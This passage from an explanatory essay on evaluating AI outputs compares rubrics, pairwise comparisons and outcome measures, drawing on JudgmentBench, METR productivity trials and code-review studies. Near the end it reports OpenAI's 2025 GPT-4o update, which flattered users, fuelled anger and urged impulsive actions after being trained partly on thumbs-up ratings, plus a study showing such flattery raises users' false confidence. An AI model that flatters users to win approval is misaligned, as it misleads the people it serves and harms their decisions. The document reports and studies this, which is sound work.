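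Harvey's experts wrote the rubrics to check whether an answer did what the task required, not to detect the differences that the prompt later created. One rubric, for a task about a deposition transcript, gives points for mentioning particular phrases. Another, for a task about which form to file, has only two criteria. In a sample of five rubrics, 80% of the 84 items related to one of the six qualities in the prompt, but most of those related to completeness. An output with better judgement or more nuance might often have earned no extra points for it.

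JudgmentBench therefore shows that these rubrics were bad at detecting these differences, but rubrics written to detect them might do much better. When someone at the talk raised this objection, Yang agreed that a full answer would require testing the best possible rubrics.

*SoK* adds that the prompt raised or lowered all six qualities together, whereas real answers differ in which issues they cover, and rubrics capture those differences well. Yang and colleagues tried a version in which some qualities were high and others low. Comparisons still did better, with a win rate of 58% against 45%, but GPT-5.4 did all the judging.

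### Experience

In JudgmentBench, the most experienced lawyers benefited least from using comparisons instead of rubrics, the opposite of what we would expect if comparisons work because experts recognise qualities they can't describe. The win rate was 5.0 points higher with comparisons for lawyers with at least 20 years' experience, and 18.7 points higher for those with four to seven years. The advantage didn't decline steadily with experience, since it was 17.2 points for lawyers with 12 to 15 years.

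Yang suggested in his talk that the pattern is probably an artefact of the rank correlation, which depends on how many judgements each lawyer made, and that the win rates are more uniform. They are, but the advantage is still smallest for the most senior group. This may be chance, since that group had only seven lawyers. Or senior lawyers may be less impressed by long documents, which would count against them in a test where the longer document was nearly always supposed to be better.

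### Model judges and deductions

Yang and colleagues also had eight language models judge the outputs. All eight recovered the intended order better by comparing outputs than by applying the rubrics. The win rates for five of them were:

| Judge | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 44.6% |
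| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.0% | 53.3% |

Claude Opus 4.8 recovered the order far better than the lawyers did, but counting words would have scored 99%, so this doesn't show that it is a better judge of legal work. GPT-5.4's comparisons also agreed only loosely with the lawyers' comparisons on how to rank the levels, with an average rank correlation of 0.375, compared with 0.200 for rubric scores.

Deductions explain much of GPT-5.4's poor result with rubrics. On average, it gave intermediate, good and excellent outputs 9.4, 9.9 and 10.3 positive points, in the intended order. But it also deducted 1.9, 2.3 and 3.0 points for faults such as invented facts and irrelevant material. The totals were 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3, so the excellent outputs came last. Without the deductions, it scored the excellent level above the intermediate one in 83% of tasks, up from 37%. The lawyers' share rose only from 57%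 to 63%.

A judge can find more faults in a longer output. If GPT-5.4's deductions were justified, some "excellent" outputs contained more mistakes and deserved their lower scores. If GPT-5.4 was too strict, the deductions hid a real difference in quality. The scores alone don't show which happened.

The companies involved have an interest in how people evaluate AI. Snorkel AI, which supplies data from experts to AI developers, recruited 40 of the 51 lawyers, and Harvey supplied the tasks and rubrics. Each company has an employee among the paper's authors. But Harvey had little to gain from a result that makes its rubrics look bad. The data are also public, so other researchers can try better rubrics on the same outputs.

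### Tests that favour rubrics

Other studies have found rubrics more useful. *SoK* describes one in which GPT-5 graded 205 student answers from four American law exams. Its grades correlated with the professors' at 0.78 to 0.93 when it had a condensed version of the professor's rubric, and at 0.66 to 0.80 when it had no rubric. Using the rubric to compare answers in pairs was no better than using it to score them. The professors presumably had their rubrics in mind when they graded, so using their grades as the standard may favour rubrics, just as the standard in JudgmentBench may favour comparisons.

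*Prosa* (2026), a benchmark of 1,000 conversations in Brazilian Portuguese, used three model judges to rank 16 systems. When the judges gave each answer a single overall score, the two judges that disagreed most placed only seven of the 16 systems in the same position. When they used a filtered set of rubric criteria, all three produced the same ranking. This shows that rubrics can make judges more consistent, but not that the ranking was right. *Prosa* also compared rubrics with overall scoring, not with pairwise comparison.

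### Clinical and statistical prediction

Unlike all these studies, research on prediction has later outcomes that show who was right. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book comparing experts' predictions with those of simple formulas, on questions such as whether prisoners would violate parole or how well students would do. According to *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, he reviewed twenty studies and found that the formulas consistently did better. Many clinical psychologists were hostile to the book.

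Later reviews by Grove and colleagues and by Kuncel and colleagues also favoured fixed rules, though the advantage can be small. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* cites a meta-analysis across psychology, medicine, forensics and finance that put it at 0.12 standard deviations. But a formula is much cheaper than an expert, so it is often the better choice even if the two are equally accurate.

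A formula may do better partly because it always treats the same information the same way. Researchers have tested this by fitting a formula to an expert's past judgements and using it in her place. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, a meta-analysis of such studies, shows that the gains vary. When 30 psychologists and psychiatrists predicted violence by patients, the formulas improved on their judgement by 0.06 on the meta-analysis's measure. In a similar study, the formulas did very slightly worse than students.

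This is a good argument for calculating the total score with a formula. It also supports fitting a rubric's weights to an expert's past choices instead of asking her to guess them. Several researchers recommend that people choose which factors matter and a statistical model combine them, which resembles an expert writing the criteria and a computer calculating the total.

Rubrics differ from formulas for predicting parole violations in other ways. A parole formula can get its weights from past cases with known results. The social worker gave 6 points to the advice about the brother because that seemed about right, and she has no known results to check that number against. Anyone can record a prisoner's age and previous convictions, while many rubric criteria need judgement to apply. In JudgmentBench, a formula added up the scores, but the quality of the result still depended on the criteria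 and the lawyers' scoring.

A prisoner can't change his past convictions to get a better score, but a developer can train a model to meet the criteria in a rubric. Meehl's experts also predicted what would happen in particular cases rather than choosing the better of two documents. His research therefore gives evaluators a reason to distrust an expert's overall score for a single output, but it is much less relevant to her pairwise choices.

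Fixed rules are most likely to beat experts when an evaluator has many past cases, factors that are easy to record, and a later result that reflects the quality she cares about. A developer who has kept records of which programs later failed may have all three, but someone evaluating advice to the woman with the ill father does not.

### Biases that comparison makes worse

Putting two answers side by side draws attention to whatever differs between them, including things that don't matter. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested this with four open models as judges. After recording which of two answers each judge preferred, they rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, without changing its facts. The judges switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of pairwise comparisons, but in only 9% of cases when they scored each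 answer separately.

The judges also rarely declared ties in direct comparisons. They were supposed to assess only whether answers followed the formatting instructions, but when both answers followed all of them, the judges declared a tie just 2% to 7% of the time. When they scored the answers separately, they gave both the same score 85% to 93% of the time. In another test, making the answers of three low-ranked models more assertive raised those models more in a pairwise ranking than in one based on separate scores.

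Separate scores may be stable partly because they are coarse. A judge that gives two answers 6 out of 7 ignores a change in tone, but it may also miss a real difference in judgement, as the rubric ties in JudgmentBench show. Tripathi and colleagues tested only three kinds of distraction and no human judges, and their separate scores were single overall ratings, not rubric totals.

Scoring against a rubric can introduce its own biases. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) found in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* that model judges tend to favour score options in particular positions on the list. For most models, averaging scores over a few random orders of the options reduced the error.

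The best method also depends on the pair of answers. In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) tested both methods on ordinary pairs and on misleading ones, in which the worse answer looked good but did not follow the instructions. Scoring each answer separately worked better on the misleading pairs, while comparing the two answers worked better on the ordinary ones. They also read the judge's explanations for 100 wrong verdicts on misleading pairs. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described the worse answer's faults but chosen it anyway.

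They therefore tried having the judge assess each answer alone before comparing the two, a method they call PREPAIR. The table shows how often the verdicts of two of the judges matched people's.

| Judge and method | Misleading pairs | Ordinary pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, separate scores | 78.1% | 61.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, comparison | 68.0% | 67.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini, PREPAIR | 78.1% | 64.1% |
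| GPT-4o, separate scores | 87.8% | 52.3% |
| GPT-4o, comparison | 85.9% | 69.4% |
| GPT-4o, PREPAIR | 86.2% | 69.5% |

PREPAIR removed GPT-4o-mini's weakness on misleading pairs but lowered its score on ordinary ones by about 3 points. GPT-4o, the stronger model, hardly changed. Both models are old, so the benefit for current ones may be small.

### Using both methods

Suppose a developer wants to compare two versions of her system on 100 requests like the woman's. She can combine the methods as follows.

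1. A rater reads one answer and notes its main strengths and faults, then does the same for the other. Only then does she choose the better one. She also says whether either answer contains an error serious enough to rule it out.
2. Other raters, who don't know the verdicts, score both answers to every fifth request with a rubric.
3. The developer reads the pairs where the rubric total and the comparison disagree, and works out why.
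4. She revises the rubric and tests it on new requests.
5. She ranks the versions by their win rates, and uses the criterion scores to decide what to fix.

At the speeds in JudgmentBench, 100 comparisons and 40 rubric scores would take a little over six hours, plus some time for the notes. Scoring all 200 answers with a rubric would take nearly 16 hours.

The notes in the first step come from PREPAIR, which Jeong and colleagues tested only on models. The separate question about serious errors is there because a high total can hide them. In a Polish study that *SoK* describes, a model judge gave three AI-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100, even though it had an examination committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis. The committee had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors.

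Using different raters for the rubric and the comparisons keeps the halo effect from making the two methods agree. When the methods disagree, either may be wrong. Raters comparing the answers would prefer the four-sentence one to the two-page one that scores 30 on the rubric. On reading both, the developer would see that the rubric has no criterion for explaining how the amount of leave depends on the brother. In another pair, she might find that the answer raters preferred was only longer and more confident. She should then correct the instructions for those raters and leave the rubric unchanged.

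Some evidence suggests that comparisons are a good source of criteria. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) had a model draw up new criteria from pairs of answers while another model was in training. In all but one case, this gave better results than several alternatives, including drawing criteria from single answers. The study used models throughout, so it doesn't show that experts would find better criteria this way.

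A simpler way to combine the methods is to give the rubric to the person or model making the comparison. *PReMISE* (2026) prompts the judge with a list of criteria and instructions to weigh those that matter for the request and give one overall verdict. This avoids fixed weights, but the developer can no longer use the comparison to check the rubric, because the rubric has influenced the verdict.

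The law exam study suggests that combining the methods may not be worth the trouble when the rubric is already good. The developer can find out from her first 20 requests. If the rubric and the comparisons nearly always favour the same answer, and the choices she checks seem right, she can continue with whichever method is cheaper.

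## Judging outputs by their results

An outcome measure records what happened after people used an output, whereas rubrics and comparisons record what someone thinks of it. Suppose people ask two versions of a system about leaving work to care for a parent, and a year later those who asked version A are more often glad of their choice than those who asked version B. The developer then has a reason to prefer A, even if no expert can explain what A does better. She doesn't need a list of criteria, which might leave something out.

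Results can also expose work that only looks good. The two-page answer that would earn all 30 points on the social worker's rubric may be so long that the woman stops reading before the ninth paragraph and resigns without asking about leave. A rater whose job is to read every word won't notice this problem.

### Two trials that contradicted first impressions

In a trial by Bean and colleagues, 1,298 members of the public worked on ten medical scenarios. According to *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024), people who used language models were no better than a control group at deciding what kind of care to seek, and worse at identifying the relevant conditions. The three models had performed well on their own. The trouble arose in the conversations, where people and models exchanged incomplete information and people had difficulty using the models'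 suggestions.

An expert who graded the models' answers to complete case descriptions would have missed all of this. Expert users don't necessarily succeed either. In a trial of 50 physicians by Goh and colleagues, access to a language model did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning over conventional resources, although the model again did well alone. However, Bean's participants were responding to invented cases, and people who are actually ill might describe their symptoms more carefully.

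METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran the second trial. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers with an average of five years' experience on their projects. The programmers listed real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and reported the time they spent on each.

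| Estimate | Change in time per task when programmers could use AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Forecast by the programmers | −24% |
| Programmers' belief after the trial | −20% |
| Measured change | +19% |

The programmers had just done the work and still believed that AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. A developer who relied on their opinions would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the tools.

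The trial was convincing partly because the programmers defined each task before it was randomly assigned. Earlier studies had counted lines of code or completed tasks, and AI can raise both numbers by making code wordier or splitting the work into smaller pieces. But Becker and colleagues studied large, mature projects with high standards for new code, and they found evidence that several features of this setting contributed to the slowdown. They do not claim that AI slows programmers everywhere.

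The tools are also out of date, since most participants used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. In August 2025, METR began a larger experiment with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the ten programmers who had returned from the first trial and by 4% for the 47 new ones. The confidence intervals for the change in time run from −38% to +9% and from −15% to +9%, so neither result rules out a slowdown.

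METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. More programmers than before refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One participant completed none of the tasks on which the coin toss ruled out AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

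In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI helped them. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, which would mean 67% less time per task. That is much more than either experiment measured, although the survey covered newer tools and different people. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

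The first trial is therefore good evidence that people can misjudge what AI does for them. It is unclear how much they misjudge it now, because METR's later experiment lost the participants and tasks that AI was most likely to help.

### When a result is usable

A result is evidence about an output only if the output influenced it, and luck may decide whether the woman is glad in six months. People who choose version A may also have more savings than people who choose B. Assigning users to versions at random evens out luck and differences such as savings on average, as long as users don't drop out of one group more than the other. The evaluator should also check that people read the advice, because advice they ignored can't have helped them.

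The result also has to arrive in time. A developer who waits a year to hear whether people are glad of their choices may have replaced both versions by then. She could instead ask after a month whether they had talked to their employers about leave, but that assumes talking to an employer is a good idea, so she would again be relying on a theory of good advice.

The measured result should also cover most of what matters. METR measured time because the projects' reviewers would normally reject poor code, which limited how far programmers could trade quality for speed. In the later experiment, however, some participants reported that their code quality or amount of documentation differed depending on whether they could use AI. Even a perfect measure of speed would not show whether the work was worth doing. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive display of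 her data, which would have taken her far longer without AI but may hardly matter to her project. In the survey, the gain in speed was threefold, while the median gain in value was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question.

Finally, the result must not be mostly chance. Evaluators can check this condition with arithmetic before they collect any data.

### How many cases are enough

Suppose people who use adviser A succeed 60% of the time and people who use adviser B succeed 55% of the time. An evaluator who doesn't know these rates wants to find out which adviser is better. By the usual convention, she accepts a 5% risk of announcing a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one. These choices give the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the formula for the cases she needs per adviser:

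*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.45) / (0.60 − 0.55)² ≈ 1,530

She therefore needs more than 3,000 people in total. If she follows only 100 for each adviser, the worse adviser will show better results more than a fifth of the time.

Now suppose raters compare the two advisers' answers to the same requests, and would prefer A's answer 67% of the time in the long run. This is about how often the lawyers in JudgmentBench chose the output that was meant to be better. To tell this rate from the 50% that she would expect if raters had no preference, with the same risks of error, the evaluator needs

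*n* = [(1.96 × √(0.50 × 0.50) + 0.84 × √(0.67 × 0.33)) / (0.67 − 0.50)]² ≈ 65

comparisons. The main reason for the smaller number is that 67% is 17 points from 50%, while the success rates are only 5 points apart. If raters preferred A just 55% of the time, she would need about 780 comparisons.

Both calculations could describe the same two advisers. Suppose A gives the better answer to 67% of requests and B to the other 33%, and that getting the better answer raises a person's chance of success by 15 percentage points. A's success rate will then be about 5 points higher than B's, since (0.67 − 0.33) × 15 ≈ 5. A clear difference in the quality of advice produces only a small difference in results because so much else affects how people's lives turn out.

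But the 65 comparisons only show which answers raters prefer. If the raters liked A's answers for their length, the evaluator could see the same 67% even if A's users do no better than B's. A developer who needs to know whether users do better needs the larger study, because more comparisons would still only show what raters prefer.

An evaluator can sometimes use fewer cases if she adjusts for predictable variation. Becker and colleagues used the programmers' forecasts to adjust for the difficulty of each task, and had each programmer work both with and without AI. An evaluator of career advice can adjust for people's savings and family circumstances, but she can't observe how two different answers would turn out for the same person.

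### Good decisions that turn out badly

When evaluators don't have thousands of cases and instead look closely at a few, knowing how each case ended will distort their judgment of whether the advice was good. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) demonstrated this effect, called outcome bias, by describing the same decision with different endings.

In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have an operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. If 70 is the life expectancy of those who survive, the operation adds nearly four years on average (0.92 × 70 + 0.08 × 55 = 68.8). His physician decided to go ahead. Twenty students rated the quality of the thinking behind this and similar decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct).

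| Decision | Average rating if it succeeded | Average rating if it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Heart surgery, physician decides | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Heart surgery, patient decides | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Liver surgery, physician decides | 0.45 | −0.30 |
| Liver surgery, patient decides | 1.05 | 0.35 |

The students knew everything relevant that the decision-maker had known, so the ending gave them no new information about the quality of the decision. They still rated the successful version higher in 44% of pairs and lower in 9%. The rest were ties, partly because each student saw both versions and many remembered their earlier answers.

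Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart surgery case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. The bias was larger than in the original, at 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations compared with 0.21 to 0.53. It appeared even among people who said outcomes should not count (0.64 standard deviations), so telling raters to ignore the result is unlikely to be enough.

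Baron and Hershey suggest that a bad outcome draws attention to the arguments against a decision. A patient's death makes the 8% risk seem more important than it did beforehand. Similarly, a rater who learns that the woman's employer refused her leave may decide that the four-sentence answer was naive, although asking did her no harm and resigning first would have left her worse off.

Outcomes are fair evidence in some circumstances. If a rater doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is some evidence that the decision-maker ignored a warning. People can also learn the actual odds from the results of many similar decisions. If an operation has a supposed 8% risk of death, one death is very little evidence of a problem, but if 30 of 100 patients die, something is wrong with the estimate or the surgeon.

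The simplest safeguard is to have raters judge the advice before they learn the result. The evaluator can then record the results separately and check, over many cases, whether the advice raters liked led to better results.

### Scoring many forecasts

Advice usually rests on predictions, which evaluators can score if the adviser states them as probabilities. A common method is the Brier score. For an event to which the adviser gives the probability *p*, the score is (1 − *p*)² if the event happens and *p*² if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. The evaluator averages the scores over many forecasts.

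Honesty is the best policy under this rule. If an event's true probability is *q*, the expected score for a forecast of *p* is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The first term is the forecaster's error, which is zero only when *p* equals *q*. The second term comes from chance, and no forecaster could remove it. It is the same for everyone who forecasts the same event, so it cancels when the evaluator compares their scores.

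Suppose employers grant 70% of requests for family leave. One adviser gives each request a 70% chance, and an overconfident adviser gives each a 90% chance. When an employer grants a request, the overconfident adviser gets the better score, 0.01 against 0.09, so she is ahead after a single case 70% of the time. When an employer refuses, she gets the worse score, 0.81 against 0.49. Over many requests, her average will be about 0.25, compared with 0.21 for the other adviser. By the convention used above, the evaluator needs about 165 independent forecasts to detect this difference reliably.

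Scoring forecasts with a formula reduces outcome bias because the score doesn't depend on how good or bad the outcome feels. An adviser who gave a 70% chance that an employer would agree loses a fixed number of points if the employer refuses, but makes up the loss over many such forecasts if 70% was right. Advisers being compared must forecast the same events, or one can get a good average by predicting only what is nearly certain. The events should also be largely independent of each other, because a hundred forecasts that all depend on whether the economy slows down next year provide little more evidence than one.

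Scoring forecasts can't replace the other methods for most advice. If the woman takes leave, no one can score a forecast of how she would have fared after resigning. An adviser can also predict employers' replies perfectly and still fail to see that the woman should talk to her brother first.

### Learning research taste from publication records

Research taste, the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing, seems well suited to outcome measures. *TASTE* used researchers' opinions of proposals as its standard, while other teams have used what later happened to papers, since journals and conferences have kept records of thousands of decisions on them.

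Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, turned published articles into short pitches that gave only the research question and the theory behind it. They sorted the journals in eight fields into four tiers of prestige, then trained small language models to predict the tier from the pitch. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. On articles outside the training data, the accuracy of the best model in each field ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology.

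For management research, the team also asked 48 journal editors and editorial board members to judge pitches.

| Judge of management pitches | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Average of 11 leading models | 31.1% |
| Individual expert, on average | 36.2% |
| Majority of experts, excluding ties | 41.6% |
| Best trained model | 59.2% |

The leading models appear to have almost no taste partly because of how the test works. When the models only had to choose which of two pitches came from a higher tier, GPT-5.2 got 78.7% right and Gemini 3.1 Pro 77.3%, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4.1 scored 76.0% before training on journal tiers and 84.3% afterwards. The untrained models could often pick the higher-ranked idea, but they misplaced the boundaries between tiers. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, put 87% of the pitches in a single tier.

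The experts may have had a similar problem. They hardly agreed on exact tiers, with a kappa of 0.047, but agreed moderately on which pitches were better. They only assigned tiers, so the results don't show how well they would have compared pitches in pairs. Each pitch also had only about three expert ratings, which is few for a majority vote.

Trained models may also be picking up on how authors write for prestigious journals. Gong and colleagues think this is unlikely because untrained models score near chance. But an untrained model hasn't learned which style goes with which tier, so its low score doesn't rule this out. When the team shortened the pitches and removed much of the framing, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, while the smaller GPT-4.1-nano's fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. The larger model had evidently learned something about the ideas themselves, but the smaller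 one seems to have depended heavily on the longer text.

In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked the narrower question of whether a planned experiment could properly test its hypothesis. They took 1,099 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and removed the results to leave only the proposal. Reviewers had rated the soundness of each full paper, and the team kept papers on which the reviewers agreed closely and dropped those with middling scores.

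On average, twelve leading models approved 74.0% of the low-scoring proposals. A stricter prompt reduced this to 19.9%, but it also reduced approval of high-scoring proposals from 91.8% to 36.2%. GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal under the stricter prompt. The model could spot serious faults, since its approval rate for good proposals fell from 77% to 1% when the team gave them experiments that didn't match their hypotheses, but it had difficulty with subtler ones.

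### Whether the records measure merit

A journal's decision depends on more than the idea. Editors saw the methods and results that Gong and colleagues removed from the pitches, so a good idea with disappointing data may have ended up in a lower tier. Competition also matters. A model that learned from decisions between 2015 and 2020 put about 50% too many recent pitches in the top tier, presumably because top journals had become harder to get into. Gong and colleagues call the tiers a proxy for how a field evaluates work, and warn that a model trained on them may inherit the field's preference for small advances within the dominant approach. Such a model may help an author choose a journal, but it is less suited to finding ideas the field wrongly ignores.

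Citations take years to build up. An evaluator can shorten the wait by measuring how fast a paper gains citations in its first year or so, but this favours methods that other researchers can quickly reuse. Gong and colleagues object that citations depend on the journal's prestige and the author's connections. Because prestigious journals attract citations, agreement between citation counts and journal tiers would be weak evidence that either one measures merit.

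Reviewers' scores are closer to what *SoundnessBench* is meant to test, but the reviewers had seen the results. Ho and colleagues therefore asked experts to judge 327 of the proposals without seeing the results, with one expert per proposal. Their published figures imply that the experts agreed with the reviewers' labels about 80% of the time, for a kappa of about 0.53. Most of the disagreements were over proposals that reviewers had scored highly. The experts considered only 69 of these 119 proposals sound. Either good results had made the reviewers more generous about the design, which would be a form of outcome bias, or the proposals left out details that would have reassured the experts. The models were also too lenient by the experts' standard, approving 64.8% of the proposals that the experts thought unsound.

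All three records arrive later than a rater's verdict, but they are still opinions from within the field and reflect its fashions. A more direct test is to carry out the proposals and see what researchers learn from them. Ho and colleagues cite studies by Si and colleagues in which ideas written by language models looked novel as proposals but could fall short of their promise once researchers carried them out. An evaluator who has the resources to run such a test should include some randomly chosen proposals that the judges rejected, because otherwise she won't find out which good ideas they missed.

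## When outcome measures mislead

Evaluating more cases reduces the effect of chance on a result, but not the effect of systematic error, which favours the same kind of output every time.

Suppose two AI systems write briefs for lawyers in employment disputes, and a developer compares their quality by counting how often each system's side wins. The briefs are equally good, but employers win 76% of these disputes. System A writes 80% of its briefs for employers, and system B writes 80% of its briefs for employees. A's side will win about 66% of the time (0.8 × 76 + 0.2 × 24) and B's about 34%. After 100 cases each, the 95% interval for A's lead runs from about 18 to 44 points. After 10,000 cases each, it runs from about 30 to 33 points, and the developer, who is treating win rate as a measure of quality, is almost certain that A writes better briefs when it doesn't.

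### Facts that decide the case

The 76% figure comes from *Does Lawyering Matter?* (Tippett, Alexander and colleagues, 2022), which studied 444 employment cases in American federal courts in which one side asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. Employers made 98% of these requests, and judges granted 76% of them.

The rules favour employers at this stage. An employee who says her colleagues harassed her over her religion has to prove every element of the claim, including that the conduct was severe or frequent enough to count as harassment. If it wasn't, the employer wins, however well her lawyer writes. Yang and colleagues cite this research as a reason not to judge briefs by their results.

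Tippett and colleagues tried to predict the winner from the text of the briefs, measuring accuracy on a scale from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect prediction. Their best model, which used the earlier cases a brief cited and how other briefs citing them had fared, scored 0.477. A prediction based only on which side had asked for the ruling scored 0.481. When the team analyzed each side's briefs separately, the best models scored only 0.177 and 0.189. Employers and employees tend to cite different cases, so the first model's score probably depended largely on which side wrote the brief, and it does not prove that good legal research wins cases.

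Even the remaining 0.18 or so doesn't measure skill alone. One of the most predictive citations was to *Hawkins v. PepsiCo*, in which a court held that a personality conflict can be a legitimate reason to dismiss someone. A lawyer who cites it may have researched the law well, or may just have a client whose facts match. Tippett and colleagues acknowledge that a brief's text reflects both the merits of the case and the lawyer's skill, but they still conclude that lawyering matters, and point to an earlier study of 102 employees' briefs in which poor quality was associated with losing. Their models used citations and wording instead of expert ratings of quality, so the results can't show how many strong briefs lost.

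An evaluator can discover this problem before reading any briefs by trying to predict the result from what was already fixed when the lawyer started writing, such as the client's identity and the type of claim. If that works about as well as predicting from the brief, the result mostly measures the case rather than the brief.

### Tests that cover part of the work

Software has an outcome measure that seems much cleaner, because a program either passes its tests or doesn't. METR's *Research Update* (2025) checked how reliable this measure is, using 18 tasks from the projects in METR's trial of how AI affects programmers' speed. An agent (a model that can edit files and run commands by itself) built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each task without seeing the tests. On average, 38% of its attempts passed. METR's researchers then read 15 of the attempts and judged that none was good enough for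 the project to accept without substantial extra work.

| Fault | Attempts that failed the tests (11) | Attempts that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting and similar errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Passing the tests correlated with a working core function, but METR could learn little from it about the other four kinds of fault. The passing attempts were still useful. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make one acceptable, about a third of the time the original programmers took to do a task from scratch.

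Four passing attempts is a very small sample. Even if half of all passing attempts were good enough to merge, a sample of four would contain none about 6% of the time. METR's own researchers also judged the code, and they knew that an AI system had written it.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) dealt with both weaknesses. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for 95 of these problems. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, and would have merged only 68% of them.

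That last figure shows that maintainers turn down a good deal of acceptable work, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with 34% of its changes accepted, for example, gets an adjusted rate of 50%. On average, the acceptance rate was 35 percentage points below the pass rate before this adjustment and 24 points below after it. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed.

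The adjustment is exactly right only if maintainers never accept a bad change. If they accept 10% of bad changes, the true share *m* of acceptable changes satisfies

0.34 = 0.68*m* + 0.10(1 − *m*)

which makes *m* 41% instead of 50%, and the real gap wider than METR's. On the other hand, some maintainers may have recognised the old human changes and waved them through. That would make 68% too high and the real gap narrower.

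Some of the rejections were for poor style, but others were because the change did not fix the problem or broke something else. The models had only one attempt, while a human programmer can revise her work after a review, so METR doesn't claim that AI systems are unable to write acceptable code. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had improved on its predecessor mainly in code quality, so the gap may be smaller for current models. METR also found weak evidence that test scores were rising faster than acceptance rates, but the difference was no longer significant when METR counted only models that led the field when released.

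The benchmark may therefore rank models reasonably well while overstating what each can do. A developer could have suspected this by asking a maintainer what she checks before accepting a change, then looking for those items in the tests. Typical tests don't measure whether the documentation is clear, for example.

### Approval before the consequences

User approval covers the whole answer, including qualities nobody thought to test, but people usually give it within seconds, before acting on the advice.

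In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw it three days after completing the release. During training, a model learns to produce replies that earn a higher reward, and OpenAI combines several sources of reward. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main source of reward, which had been keeping flattery in check.

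An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward gives an honest reply 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' verdicts give the honest reply 5 and the flattering one 9. The honest reply wins 7.1 to 6.9 if users' verdicts make up 30% of the total, but loses 6.8 to 7.2 if they make up 40%. The winner changes when users' verdicts pass one-third of the total, and a developer who looked at either source of reward alone would see nothing unusual at that point.

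OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the problem. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the release checks measured flattery, so OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impression and the favourable results. It released the update, which it now calls the wrong decision. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

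OpenAI published no figures for how much users had liked the update or how much more the model flattered them, so outsiders can't tell how large the gap was. They also can't tell how much the thumbs-up data contributed, because the update changed several things at once. The testers were right this time, but one success doesn't show how often such misgivings are right. OpenAI could find out by recording the testers' verdict on every update before release and comparing it with what happens afterwards. It has since said that it will block releases based on such impressions, even when tests with users look good.

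*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured a gap of this kind. In one experiment, 804 people read about a quarrel in which Reddit users had judged the narrator to be in the wrong. They then read an AI reply that either took the narrator's side or did not, and answered questions as if they were the narrator. In a second, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a flattering or non-flattering version of an AI system over eight rounds.

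| Effect of the flattering version | Someone else's quarrel | Own quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the reply's quality | +9% | +9% |
| Belief in being right | +62% | +25% |
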